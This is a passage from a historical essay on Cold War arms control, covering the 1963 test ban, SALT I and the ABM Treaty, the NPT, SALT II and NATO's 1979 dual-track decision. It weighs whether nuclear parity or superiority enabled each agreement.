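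*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) follows the negotiations through declassified American documents. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. They concluded that a network of about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Underground tests were harder to identify because a small explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. If the instrument readings were not enough to distinguish the two, someone might have to visit the site. The scientists left open who would staff the posts and who would decide on a visit.

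Their report was encouraging enough for Eisenhower to offer a one-year suspension of American tests. Negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and within days all three governments had stopped testing. This informal moratorium lasted until September 1961.

*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) estimates that the control posts alone in the West's plan for policing a permanent ban would have needed about 10,000 people, more than twice the staff of the United Nations Secretariat. At first the West wanted none of a post's technicians to be citizens of the host country. Soviet negotiators wanted the host country to supply most of the staff, and wanted a veto over inspections. American officials also hoped inspections would tell them more than whether anyone had tested. In January 1959 Eisenhower and his advisers discussed how valuable it would be to have "qualified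 observers" inside the Soviet Union.

American experts then made the task look harder than it was. Air Force analysts studied a series of underground tests from late 1958 and concluded that far more earthquakes would look like explosions on instruments than the Geneva scientists had thought. The analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that the mistake took years to come out. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, also argued that a government could muffle a test by holding it in a huge cavity, which in theory could make a 100-kiloton explosion look like one of half a kiloton. Even a 10-kiloton test would have needed a cavity of about a million cubic metres, and some officials doubted that anyone could dig one. Still, Eisenhower concluded in July 1959 that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

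The two sides nearly reached a deal in early 1960. The United States proposed banning all tests except underground ones below about 20 kilotons, and the Soviet Union agreed on condition that both sides also suspend those smaller tests for a time. The leaders planned to settle the length of the suspension and the number of annual inspections at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, which ended the chance of an agreement at the summit. That July the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, but the West was asking for 20, enough to check about a fifth of the larger tremors that its instruments could not identify.

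### Each side refused when it wanted to test

The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Two days later President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, without inspectors. Khrushchev refused, and the Soviet Union went on to explode the largest bomb in history. In late November, after finishing that series of tests, it made its own proposal for an uninspected ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, along with a pause in underground testing.

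This time the West refused. Jacobson and Stein think Western governments wanted, perhaps above all, to remain free to test if the Soviet series had changed the military balance. American and British experts had told Kennedy and Macmillan in December that the United States was still ahead overall, but that without American atmospheric tests the Soviet Union could take the lead in two or three years. The United States resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962.

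In August 1962 the West offered a choice between a comprehensive ban with inspection and a limited one without it. The Soviet Union, which was testing again that year, rejected both. Within five months, the United States and the Soviet Union had each turned down a similar ban when it expected to gain from its next tests, although the ratio of warheads had barely changed. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* (Kimball and Boese, 2003). By the following summer both rivals had completed a large series, so each had less to lose by stopping.

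After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the argument over the number of inspections resumed. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December that he would accept two or three a year. He believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, but Dean denied saying this. Better earthquake data had helped bring the American figure down from 20 to between eight and ten, and Kennedy authorised his negotiator to settle for five. The Soviet side would not go above three, and in March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

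On 10 June, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for an easing of the Cold War, announced new talks in Moscow and promised to hold no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries refrained. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he said he would accept a ban limited to the atmosphere, space and water, and this time he did not insist on a pause in underground testing.

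The talks opened on 15 July. Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, the American and British negotiators, first raised a comprehensive ban, but Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. He compared Western promises that the inspectors would not spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The negotiators initialled the limited treaty on 25 July. Khrushchev had also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but received only a promise that the Western governments would consult their allies about it.

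### How far ahead the United States was

On 13 August the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that American nuclear forces were "manifestly superior" to Soviet ones and that American warheads numbered in "the tens of thousands", according to Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara’s Senate Testimony Today*. The United States had more than 500 missiles and would have 1,700 by 1966, while the Soviet Union had a fraction as many. The journalist I. F. Stone, in The New York Review of Books (1970), cites a contemporary London estimate that the Soviet Union had at least 75 intercontinental missiles in early 1963.

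McNamara argued that the treaty would protect this lead. Underground testing was difficult and expensive, and the United States had more experience with it, so the ban would slow Soviet progress and "prolong the duration of our technological superiority". Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* reported that he called the treaty "a product of Western strength". In March 1958, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had similarly advised Eisenhower that a test ban would leave the United States with important technical advantages.

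The Soviet Union, however, was ahead in one area of warhead design. The table shows how much explosive power each country could get from a pound of warhead without further tests, according to the CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1963).

| Warhead weight (pounds) | United States (kilotons per pound) | Soviet Union (kilotons per pound) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| 2,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
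| 4,000 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 6,000 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 25,000 | No modern design identified | 4.0 |

The American lead was in lighter warheads, which suited small missiles and battlefield weapons. A 25,000-pound Soviet warhead could yield 100 megatons, but the Soviet Union probably had no missile that could carry one between continents.

CIA director John McCone thought this Soviet lead mattered. On 2 July, in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense*, McCone (1963) warned that a ban would preserve the lead in weapons of 13 to 100 megatons. He expected the United States to have three or four times as many missiles as the Soviet Union, but the Soviets were strengthening their launch sites, and more testing would have let the Americans make warheads three to five times as powerful at the same weight. He was writing about a ban on all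 tests, but his point about very large bombs also applied to a limited ban, because no one could contain such explosions underground.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) had similar doubts about a comprehensive ban. In April they told McNamara that the United States could achieve or maintain superiority in every area of nuclear technology only by testing "in all environments". They feared that the Soviet Union would test small weapons below the threshold of detection while the United States kept its word. A limited ban largely removed this worry because it allowed both countries to test small weapons underground.

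McCone seems to have overrated the largest bombs, judging by the CIA's own figures. To severely damage the underground silo of an American Minuteman missile, a 1.2-megaton warhead had to land within 0.43 miles of it, and a 100-megaton warhead within 1.9 miles. The larger warhead had more than 80 times the explosive power but could miss by only about four times the distance, so making missiles more accurate was more worthwhile than making warheads bigger. According to Time, McNamara also argued that several smaller warheads could do more damage to cities than one huge one, and that the giant missiles needed to carry very large warheads would be hard to protect.

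### The price of Senate approval

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs could have defeated it. According to Phil Goulding, the Pentagon's former press chief, whom Stone quotes, McNamara spent several days going through the treaty with the Chiefs. They came to agree that unlimited testing was more dangerous than the treaty, partly because it was letting the Soviet Union narrow the gap with the United States.

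In return for their support, the Chiefs obtained four safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better monitoring of other countries. Some senior officers still objected. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber and missile force, told senators he doubted the United States could or would keep its superiority under the treaty, according to NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*.

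The CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) reproduces part of the Senate debate of 11 September. Strom Thurmond, an opponent, pointed out that the Soviet Union had secretly prepared to break the testing moratorium and had learned a great deal before the Americans were ready to respond. He thought it could do the same again. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, answered that the moratorium had been an exchange of statements, not a treaty. He added that the United States would keep its laboratories working and could detect any violation large enough to matter. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

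American superiority made the Senate vote on the treaty much easier to win. Kennedy and McNamara could argue that the treaty was safe because the United States was ahead, and useful because it would help preserve that lead. It is much less clear whether superiority also persuaded Khrushchev.

### Why Khrushchev accepted

McNamara credited the treaty to Western strength, but the timing fits poorly. The United States was already far ahead in warheads when Moscow refused the earlier offers, and the ratio of American to Soviet warheads had fallen since then. Roger Hilsman, a State Department official under Kennedy whom Stone quotes, made a better version of the argument. He thought Soviet leaders had put missiles in Cuba because they faced a strategic imbalance, a quarrel with China and more demands on their economy than it could meet. These problems remained after the Soviets withdrew the missiles,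 he argued, and pushed Khrushchev toward a treaty. On this view, superiority mattered because it made competition costly. But a ban that allowed both countries to keep building weapons could not save Moscow much money by itself.

The Cuban crisis gave both leaders a strong reason to reduce the danger of war. The summary of *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, a book by Kennedy's atomic energy chief, Seaborg, dates the growth of trust between them from the peaceful end of the crisis. Khrushchev offered inspections less than two months later, but he kept rejecting a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. The crisis probably made him want an agreement, but it doesn't explain why he accepted a limited one.

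Fear of fallout helps to explain what the treaty covered. It seems to have mattered more to Western governments than to Khrushchev, who told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that the Soviet Union would not need a clean atmosphere if the Western powers attacked it, according to a record in the Digital Archive. He did care about world opinion, and in July 1963 he thought a ban in three environments would satisfy it. Fear of fallout explains the treaty's timing less well, because people had been protesting against fallout since the mid-1950s, and in a Gallup poll of July 1961 Americans supported testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library.

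Of the possible reasons for Khrushchev's decision, the quarrel with China fits the timing best. He accepted the limited ban three days before Soviet and Chinese leaders met in Moscow to discuss their differences, and those talks became bitter while the test-ban talks made progress. China was preparing its first nuclear test. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as the only people refusing to cooperate on an emotional issue, and the wife of the Soviet foreign minister told the American ambassador that the treaty would help call China to account when it tested. But Khrushchev showed no interest in Kennedy's idea of joint action against the Chinese programme, and he told Harriman that a China with nuclear weapons would be "more restrained". He may have cared more about winning the argument within the Communist world than about stopping China from getting the bomb.

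Soviet leaders also worried about West Germany. Washington was promoting a Multilateral Force, a nuclear-armed fleet in which West Germany and other allies would take part. Kennedy's advisers saw it as a way to discourage a separate German bomb, while Moscow saw it as a step toward one. The test ban made it harder for West Germany to develop its own weapon, but it did not rule out the fleet. American analysts had described a test ban as early as 1958 as a way for Moscow to hinder new nuclear powers while giving up little. This motive therefore probably made the treaty attractive without determining when Khrushchev signed.

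### What inspectors would have seen

The imbalance in nuclear strength did influence the kind of treaty the two sides could sign. Khrushchev later wrote that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The JFK Library explains that Soviet leaders had vastly exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons they could deliver, and feared that inspectors would expose this. Khrushchev was right that Washington hoped for such information. He also had reason to be suspicious, because Soviet counter-intelligence had just caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had given the Americans and British valuable information on the Soviet strategic position.

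The negotiators avoided the problem by banning only tests that each country could detect from outside. The CIA told the Joint Chiefs that the American system had a good chance of detecting an atmospheric explosion of five kilotons or more over the Soviet Union or China, and it expected satellites to extend detection far into space. Underground tests stayed legal because banning them would have required inspectors the weaker side would not admit.

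By allowing underground tests, the treaty also left the Soviet Union free to catch up. The CIA expected that after some years of unlimited underground testing, Soviet scientists would overcome the American lead in light warheads, and that both countries would eventually approach the same physical limits. When China attacked the treaty, the Soviet government replied that it could still test underground and add to its stockpile. By contrast, Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, wrote that even a limited ban required Moscow to accept permanent American superiority, and McNamara told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the United States would keep a technology which the Soviets would "never be able to obtain".

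McNamara acknowledged that a properly inspected comprehensive ban would have preserved the American lead better than the limited treaty. Moscow therefore had a military reason to prefer the limited treaty, apart from its concern about spying. But it had called for a comprehensive ban for years, so this was probably not its main reason for refusing one.

### A narrow treaty as evidence

The test ban refutes the strong version of the parity thesis, that arms control requires equality. A defender could reply that Soviet leaders felt equal. Fulbright suggested that the tests of 1961 and 1962 had convinced Soviet scientists of their "rough technical parity" with the United States in many critical areas, though he admitted that he was guessing. In 1961 the American ambassador in Moscow had reported Khrushchev's private view that the two countries were about equally able to damage each other. But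 if a country with less than a sixth of its rival's warheads counts as equal, the thesis no longer explains why limits on strategic missiles came only after the Soviet Union had built many more of them.

The 1963 treaty is consistent with the weaker version of the claim, that unequal rivals usually manage only narrow agreements, because it did not cap any country's arsenal. The Soviet stockpile more than tripled over the next nine years. When a senator asked McNamara whether the treaty would reduce the American military budget or even hold it steady, he said it would have no effect. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, expected spending to rise.

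Stone argued in 1970 that the treaty had merely moved the arms race underground. He obtained figures from the Atomic Energy Commission showing 98 American tests before the treaty and 210 since. The first number is much too low. Burr and Montford put the American total at close to 200 by September 1961. But even on their count, the United States had tested about two and a half times as often per year since the treaty as it had from 1945 to September 1961. Engineers used the underground tests to develop warheads for missile defence and for missiles that carried several warheads.

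For the same reason, the treaty gives limited support to those who wanted strength first. The United States got an agreement while it was ahead, but the agreement neither restricted the weapons in which it led nor required the Soviet Union to give any up. The treaty shows that unequal rivals can agree on a narrow measure that each can check from outside the other's territory, provided the weaker one can keep trying to catch up.

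Supporters reply that a narrow treaty could still open the way to others. In February 1963 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubted that a test ban would do much to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but thought it would greatly improve the chances of further measures that might. Kennedy called the treaty a first step, and Kimball and Boese regard it as a precedent for later agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

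The precedent did less to limit the two countries' own arsenals. In July 1963 Khrushchev also suggested freezing military budgets, reducing the troops in Germany and posting observers at airfields and railway junctions to guard against surprise attack. Harriman had instructions to concentrate on the test ban, and nothing came of these ideas. Stone considered this a lost opportunity, though Khrushchev's proposals were too general to show what he would have accepted. The treaty also weakened public pressure for a comprehensive ban, as Kimball and Boese point out, because the explosions were now out of sight and the fallout had declined. Governments did not complete a comprehensive ban until 1996.

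## SALT I and the ABM Treaty: agreement at parity

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear forces in May 1972, nine years after the test ban. By then the Soviet Union had more missile launchers than the United States, so SALT I is the best case for the parity thesis. If the thesis is right, Soviet leaders should have refused limits while they were behind and accepted them once they caught up. The United States should also have failed whenever it asked for limits that openly favoured it.

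### From refusal to talks, 1964 to 1969

In 1964 Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed a freeze on American and Soviet strategic forces. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), the Soviet Union refused because it was behind and a freeze would have made the American lead permanent. It built missiles instead, and in December 1966 a draft Defense Department memorandum for Johnson, *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), reported that the Soviet Union was adding land-based missiles faster than American intelligence had forecast and had begun to build a missile defence around Moscow. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 land-based launchers by mid-1968, against 1,054 American ones. By May 1972 it had an estimated 1,618 in service or under construction, according to the Aerospace Corporation's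 *Interim Agreement* (2021).

Johnson had to decide whether to build a missile defence too. According to *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967* (1967), one adviser at a White House meeting in January 1967 opposed deployment until the United States had tried diplomacy, but thought the budget might include some parts that took a long time to build, to improve the US bargaining position. That month Johnson proposed talks in a letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who agreed in principle but set no date.

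Johnson and Kosygin met in June at Glassboro, New Jersey. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* later summarised what they said about arms. When Johnson asked for talks on missile defences, Kosygin replied that offensive weapons did much more to cause tension. Over lunch McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin seemed to think the Americans wanted to restrict only defences, and he said he would agree if they considered the two kinds of weapon together. He was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had described offensive weapons as cheaper than defensive ones. Two days later Johnson asked repeatedly when and where McNamara could meet Soviet officials. Kosygin answered that talk of cutting military budgets would be academic while the Vietnam War went on.

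Kieninger thinks Soviet leaders wanted to reach parity before they negotiated, though he also notes that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had not authorized Kosygin to bargain at Glassboro. Kosygin himself blamed Vietnam and the Middle East for the delay, but that doesn't rule out Kieninger's explanation, because a government that is waiting to catch up is unlikely to say so.

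In June 1968 Kosygin wrote that Moscow was ready for a more concrete exchange of views. The Soviet Union was catching up quickly by then, which fits the parity thesis. But Johnson had also decided after Glassboro to build a small missile defence, Sentinel, which Moscow might have wanted to stop.

The rest of the delay had causes other than the nuclear balance. Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia that August, which kept the talks from opening. Richard Nixon, who won the presidential election in November, told Soviet leaders that no agreement Johnson reached would bind him. His own government took until November 1969 to settle its position and begin talks in Helsinki.

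### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Before the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over their own arsenals, they agreed on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, showed that a very poor country could build a bomb. According to Cameron, a committee led by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, warned that if countries in Asia and the Middle East did the same, West Germany could not realistically be expected to hold back. Moscow had long feared a West German bomb.

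In the second half of 1966, the United States quietly dropped the Multilateral Force, its proposed allied nuclear fleet. The Soviet Union accepted a permanent West German seat on NATO's committee on nuclear planning and stopped asking for wording that would have prevented allied forces from training to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime. These compromises cleared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

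The Soviet Union was still well behind in warheads, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted neither superpower's arsenal, so the imbalance hardly mattered. In this the treaty resembles the test ban and is consistent with the weak version of the parity thesis. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that weaker states never accept formal inequality. Most of the world's governments eventually agreed to do without nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers promised only to pursue disarmament measures, not to conclude any. Matthew Harries, whom Cameron cites, argues that enough of these governments accepted the terms because they valued the security they would gain from one another's restraint. India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa refused to sign.

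### Missile defence as leverage

Nixon wanted to stop the Soviet missile build-up but had few offensive weapons to trade, because the United States was not building any more launchers. In March 1969 he replaced the Sentinel missile-defence plan with Safeguard, which called for 12 sites, the first of which would protect missile silos. According to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, Safeguard was much more ambitious on paper than the Soviet system around Moscow. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, believed Safeguard gave them the leverage to obtain limits on Soviet missiles.

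Moscow wanted to limit defences without limiting missiles. In December 1970 it formally proposed settling defences first and leaving offensive weapons for later, which would have let it keep building missiles. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger bypassed the State Department and the official delegation and privately offered the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a deal. The United States would accept a treaty on defences if Moscow started no new land-based missiles and kept negotiating on offensive weapons. In February Dobrynin confirmed that Soviet leaders accepted the link in principle, and the two governments announced it on 20 May.

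The case for negotiating from strength therefore has some support even at parity. Soviet leaders wanted a treaty that limited only defences, but they accepted a freeze on missiles to get those limits. Safeguard was mostly a plan, however, and it gave Washington leverage only because Washington was prepared to give most of it up. In 1952, by contrast, Western governments had refused to bargain over West German rearmament, which Moscow also wanted to stop.

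Opposition in the Senate also limited the leverage that Safeguard provided. In August 1969 the Senate split 50-50 over the programme's first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. In early 1971 Nixon was still asking leading senators not to undercut him by opposing the programme.

The freeze may not have constrained Moscow much, either. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office conceded that the Soviet Union might not have intended to build more land-based missiles anyway. The notes estimated that without an agreement it could have 80 to 85 modern submarines with more than 1,000 missiles in five years. The agreement allowed it 62 submarines and 950 missiles.

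### The terms of May 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, let each country defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation, the areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, and the treaty banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* explains that neither country could build a nationwide defence, so each country's missiles could still reach the other. The two governments later reduced the limit to one area each.

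The Interim Agreement ran for five years. Neither side could start building fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972. Each could add submarine launchers up to a ceiling, but only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers. Both could put better missiles into existing silos, but could not convert silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones such as the Soviet SS-9. Each would monitor the other's compliance with its own satellites and other national means, and both promised not to interfere with these or hide weapons from them.

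In the table below, the launcher figures come from the Aerospace Corporation and the bomber figures from Kissinger's office. The warhead figures are the Pentagon's count for mid-1972. The Soviet launcher totals include launchers under construction.

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Limited by SALT I? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 | Yes |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 (up to 710 allowed) | 740 (up to 950 allowed) | Yes |
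| Heavy bombers | About 450 | About 190 | No |
| Strategic warheads | 5,700 | 2,500 | No |

The Soviet Union kept 2,358 launchers and the United States 1,710 because the agreement froze each force at roughly its existing size. The Americans gave up little, because they had no plans for more land-based missiles and their next submarine could not be ready before 1978. They were also fitting existing missiles with several separately aimed warheads, known as MIRVs, which the agreement did not restrict. According to the briefing notes, this would raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman force from about 1,100 to 2,100.

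The negotiators left out bombers largely because they could not agree on which aircraft to count. The Soviet Union wanted to count every American aircraft that could drop a nuclear weapon on its territory, including those at bases in Europe. It did not want to count its own medium-range missiles, which could hit Western Europe but not the United States. It also claimed the right to build more submarines if America's NATO allies did, and the United States rejected that claim.

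American officials knew the launcher totals would be hard to defend at home. Marshall Wright, who dealt with Congress for the State Department, doubted that most voters would accept the argument that only the Soviets had been building. In a memorandum that Kieninger quotes, he predicted that they would ask "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one".

### Parity without equal numbers

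The United States and the Soviet Union differed on every measure in the table. Parity in 1972 meant that each side's advantages roughly offset the other's and that neither could expect to escape retaliation. That June, Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that more power no longer necessarily brought more "usable political strength".

This definition is so loose that a historian could call almost any balance parity once the two sides had signed. The negotiations are a better test, because the United States tried to gain or keep a clear advantage on two subjects.

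In 1971 the Pentagon came to believe that Congress would pay for four missile defence sites, and the American delegation asked for four to the Soviet Union's one. It later asked for two to one. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018), Soviet negotiators held out for equal numbers, and Nixon and Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept nothing else. The parity thesis predicts this insistence on equality.

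SALT I did not limit MIRVs, in which the United States was clearly ahead, having first tested them in August 1968, well before the Soviet Union. Washington offered to limit testing and deployment, with on-site inspections, while Moscow offered to limit production and deployment, without them. The American terms would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing a weapon it had not yet developed, while the Soviet terms would have let it go on testing until it caught up. Neither side accepted the other's offer.

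Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, which may also help explain that failure. But Kieninger points out that satellites and radar could probably have monitored a ban on flight tests if it came early enough. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted to halt MIRVs and missile defences while there was still time. Nixon and Kissinger refused because they wanted to keep the American lead.

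### Maurer and competitive arms control

John Maurer argues in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018) that the United States sought an advantage through SALT even though it signed on equal terms. In his account, once the United States had lost its lead in numbers, it used arms control to direct the competition toward electronics, precision manufacturing and computing, where it was stronger. Limits on launchers kept the Soviet Union from answering better American missiles with more Soviet ones. Parity helped because American leaders could present such limits as fair.

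American officials came to support the ABM Treaty for different reasons. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, expected American technology eventually to produce a much better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build. They wanted all 12 Safeguard sites at first, but after the Senate's tied vote they doubted that Congress would pay for more than two, and they began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same number. Smith and the secretary of state, William Rogers, wanted strict limits because they thought missile defences threatened the balance between the two countries, whoever built them.

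Laird and Packard wanted to postpone the competition in missile defence until the United States was better placed to win it. A complete ban would have been easier to verify, but it would have ended the American test programme. The treaty instead allowed research, testing at agreed ranges and a small working system. American officials also insisted on a clause that let either country withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake. President George W. Bush invoked that clause in December 2001 and began building a missile-defence site in Alaska the following June, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

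Maurer's account complicates the parity thesis, because these officials signed on equal terms while expecting to pull ahead. In the earlier bargaining illustration, such optimism makes a deal harder, since each side expects to do well in a race. But the Interim Agreement stopped only part of the race. Americans could expect to gain from better technology, and Soviet planners from putting more warheads on their larger missiles, so each side's optimism about the weapons it did not limit may have made the limits easier to accept. This explanation is more certain for Washington than for Moscow, because Maurer calls the evidence on Soviet motives limited and mixed.

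It is less clear that the strategy worked. Kieninger calls the decision to go ahead with MIRVs self-defeating. The Soviet Union began to deploy its own in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Its missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, and Maurer accepts that their size generally offset the American improvements for a time. The United States gained a few years' lead, but accurate Soviet MIRVs then made its own missile silos more vulnerable.

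Maurer's evidence also shows that Nixon was far from negotiating from the strength he wanted. He missed the superiority the United States had held during the Cuban missile crisis, but he faced a Congress reluctant to fund new weapons and a rival that was building them quickly. According to the briefing notes, the United States could not race the Soviet Union in numbers of missiles until 1978. The agreement slowed Soviet programmes while Washington could not match them.

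### Other reasons to agree

Kissinger told the Senate that the agreements resulted from mutual vulnerability, since each country could destroy the other and both therefore had an interest in preventing war. This explains well why they limited defences, which might have encouraged one side to think it could survive a nuclear exchange. It explains the timing less well, because Kennedy had recognised American vulnerability by 1963. Nixon also did not act as if vulnerability had made further advantages pointless. Shortly before the Moscow summit, he told Kissinger that he "couldn't care less" about SALT, and he went ahead with MIRVs, a new submarine, a new bomber and a new land-based missile.

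Economic strain mattered on both sides, but it explains why Nixon could not build his way back to superiority better than it explains what he and Brezhnev agreed. Eric Edelman, in his brief for CSBA, attributes the 1972 agreements largely to the Vietnam War, which was draining American resources and distracting Washington from its rivalry with Moscow. Nixon thought that civilian leaders in Moscow wanted better relations because of their own economic difficulties, while the Soviet military resisted arms control. The ABM Treaty spared both countries a costly race in defences. But the Interim Agreement left so many weapons unrestricted that it could not have saved either country much, and Kieninger argues that it pushed Nixon's government to spend more on strategic weapons.

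Soviet leaders had another motive, which was to win Western acceptance of the borders and governments that the Second World War had left in Europe. Willy Brandt, who became West German chancellor in 1969, signed a treaty with Moscow on Germany's postwar borders, and the four occupying powers were negotiating an agreement on Berlin. Kissinger thought Moscow's eagerness for the Berlin agreement gave him leverage over SALT, and in 1971 he was prepared to hold up the Berlin talks even if the delay brought down Brandt's government, according to Garrity and Mahan. He also hoped that the American approach to China would make Soviet leaders more accommodating. These pressures peaked in 1971, so they fit the timing of the breakthrough better than mutual vulnerability does.

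Domestic politics also pressed Nixon to reach an agreement quickly. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on Paul Nitze's years as the Pentagon's representative at the talks, says that Nixon and Kissinger cared little about the details of an agreement and wanted one before the 1972 election campaign. Nixon's tapes partly support this. He often recalled the credit Kennedy had won for the test ban, though he and Kissinger thought the ban had little strategic value.

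Parity is still needed to explain the terms. Berlin, China and the election gave the two leaders reasons to sign something in 1972, but they don't explain why Moscow refused a freeze in 1964 or why it would not accept fewer missile-defence sites than the United States.

### SALT II

The second round of talks began with the two sides closer to equality than ever but took almost seven years to produce a treaty. President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline at Vladivostok in November 1974, but divisions inside Ford's administration kept him from completing the treaty. Jimmy Carter made a SALT II treaty one of his main foreign policy goals when he took office in January 1977, according to *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996). He and Brezhnev signed it in Vienna in June 1979.

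SALT II replaced the unequal limits that had most angered the Senate when it accepted SALT I seven years earlier. It set the same ceiling for both countries, 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, which was to fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981. It also capped the number of missiles with MIRVs.

Maurer notes that SALT II's equal ceilings did not satisfy conservative critics, who objected that the treaty failed to limit the size of the Soviet missile force. A large missile counted the same as a small one, although it could carry many more warheads. Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, became one of SALT II's best-known opponents. SALT II also did not cover the SS-20, a new Soviet missile aimed at Western Europe.

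The SALT II treaty was already in trouble when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Both governments still said they would respect its main limits, and they largely did until 1986, when the United States exceeded them. Rough parity had helped the negotiators find terms, but senators still disagreed about what to count, and relations between the two countries became too poor for a vote.

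## From NATO's dual-track decision to the INF Treaty, 1979 to 1987

SALT II did not limit the SS-20, and the dispute over that missile led to the INF Treaty, the agreement people most often cite as a success for negotiation from strength. In 1979 NATO decided to place new American missiles in Western Europe and offered to negotiate before they arrived. The first missiles arrived in late 1983. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty and agreed to destroy all their missiles of this kind.

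### The missile that worried Helmut Schmidt

The Soviet Union had aimed missiles at Western Europe for years before the SS-20. The older SS-4 and SS-5 were inaccurate and carried one warhead each. They took a long time to prepare and were hard to move or hide, so NATO hoped to destroy them before launch. The SS-20, which began to replace them in the mid-1970s, used solid fuel and travelled on a vehicle, so its crew could hide it and fire it quickly. It carried three warheads, each accurate to about 300 metres by Richter's estimate in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Its range of 5,000 kilometres let it reach most West European capitals from deep inside the Soviet Union, but was just short of the 5,500 kilometres at which SALT II counted a missile as intercontinental.

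In a London lecture in October 1977, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, argued that the Soviet advantage in Europe was becoming more dangerous as SALT made the superpowers equal in intercontinental weapons. Since 1967 NATO's strategy had been "flexible response", which meant answering an attack at an appropriate level. But NATO had no land-based missile comparable to the Soviet SS-20. If SS-20s struck Western Europe, an American president might have to reply with intercontinental missiles and expose American cities to retaliation. West Germans feared that he would hold back and that a nuclear war would stay in Europe, which they called "decoupling". Parity in long-range weapons had made SALT possible, but it also made allies less willing to accept an imbalance in other weapons.

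American officials were less worried. They had already assigned some long-range weapons to NATO's commander in Europe, and they had no equivalent of the SS-20 in development. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, write that President Carter's government agreed to a response to calm the Europeans. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, similarly argue that the decision was at least as much about the alliance's credibility as about the Soviet threat.

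### Two tracks and a deadline

NATO's foreign and defence ministers, without the French, met in Brussels on 12 December 1979. They decided to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, each with one warhead. In their communiqué (NATO, 1979), they also promised to withdraw 1,000 other American warheads from Europe and to fit the 572 new ones within the reduced total.

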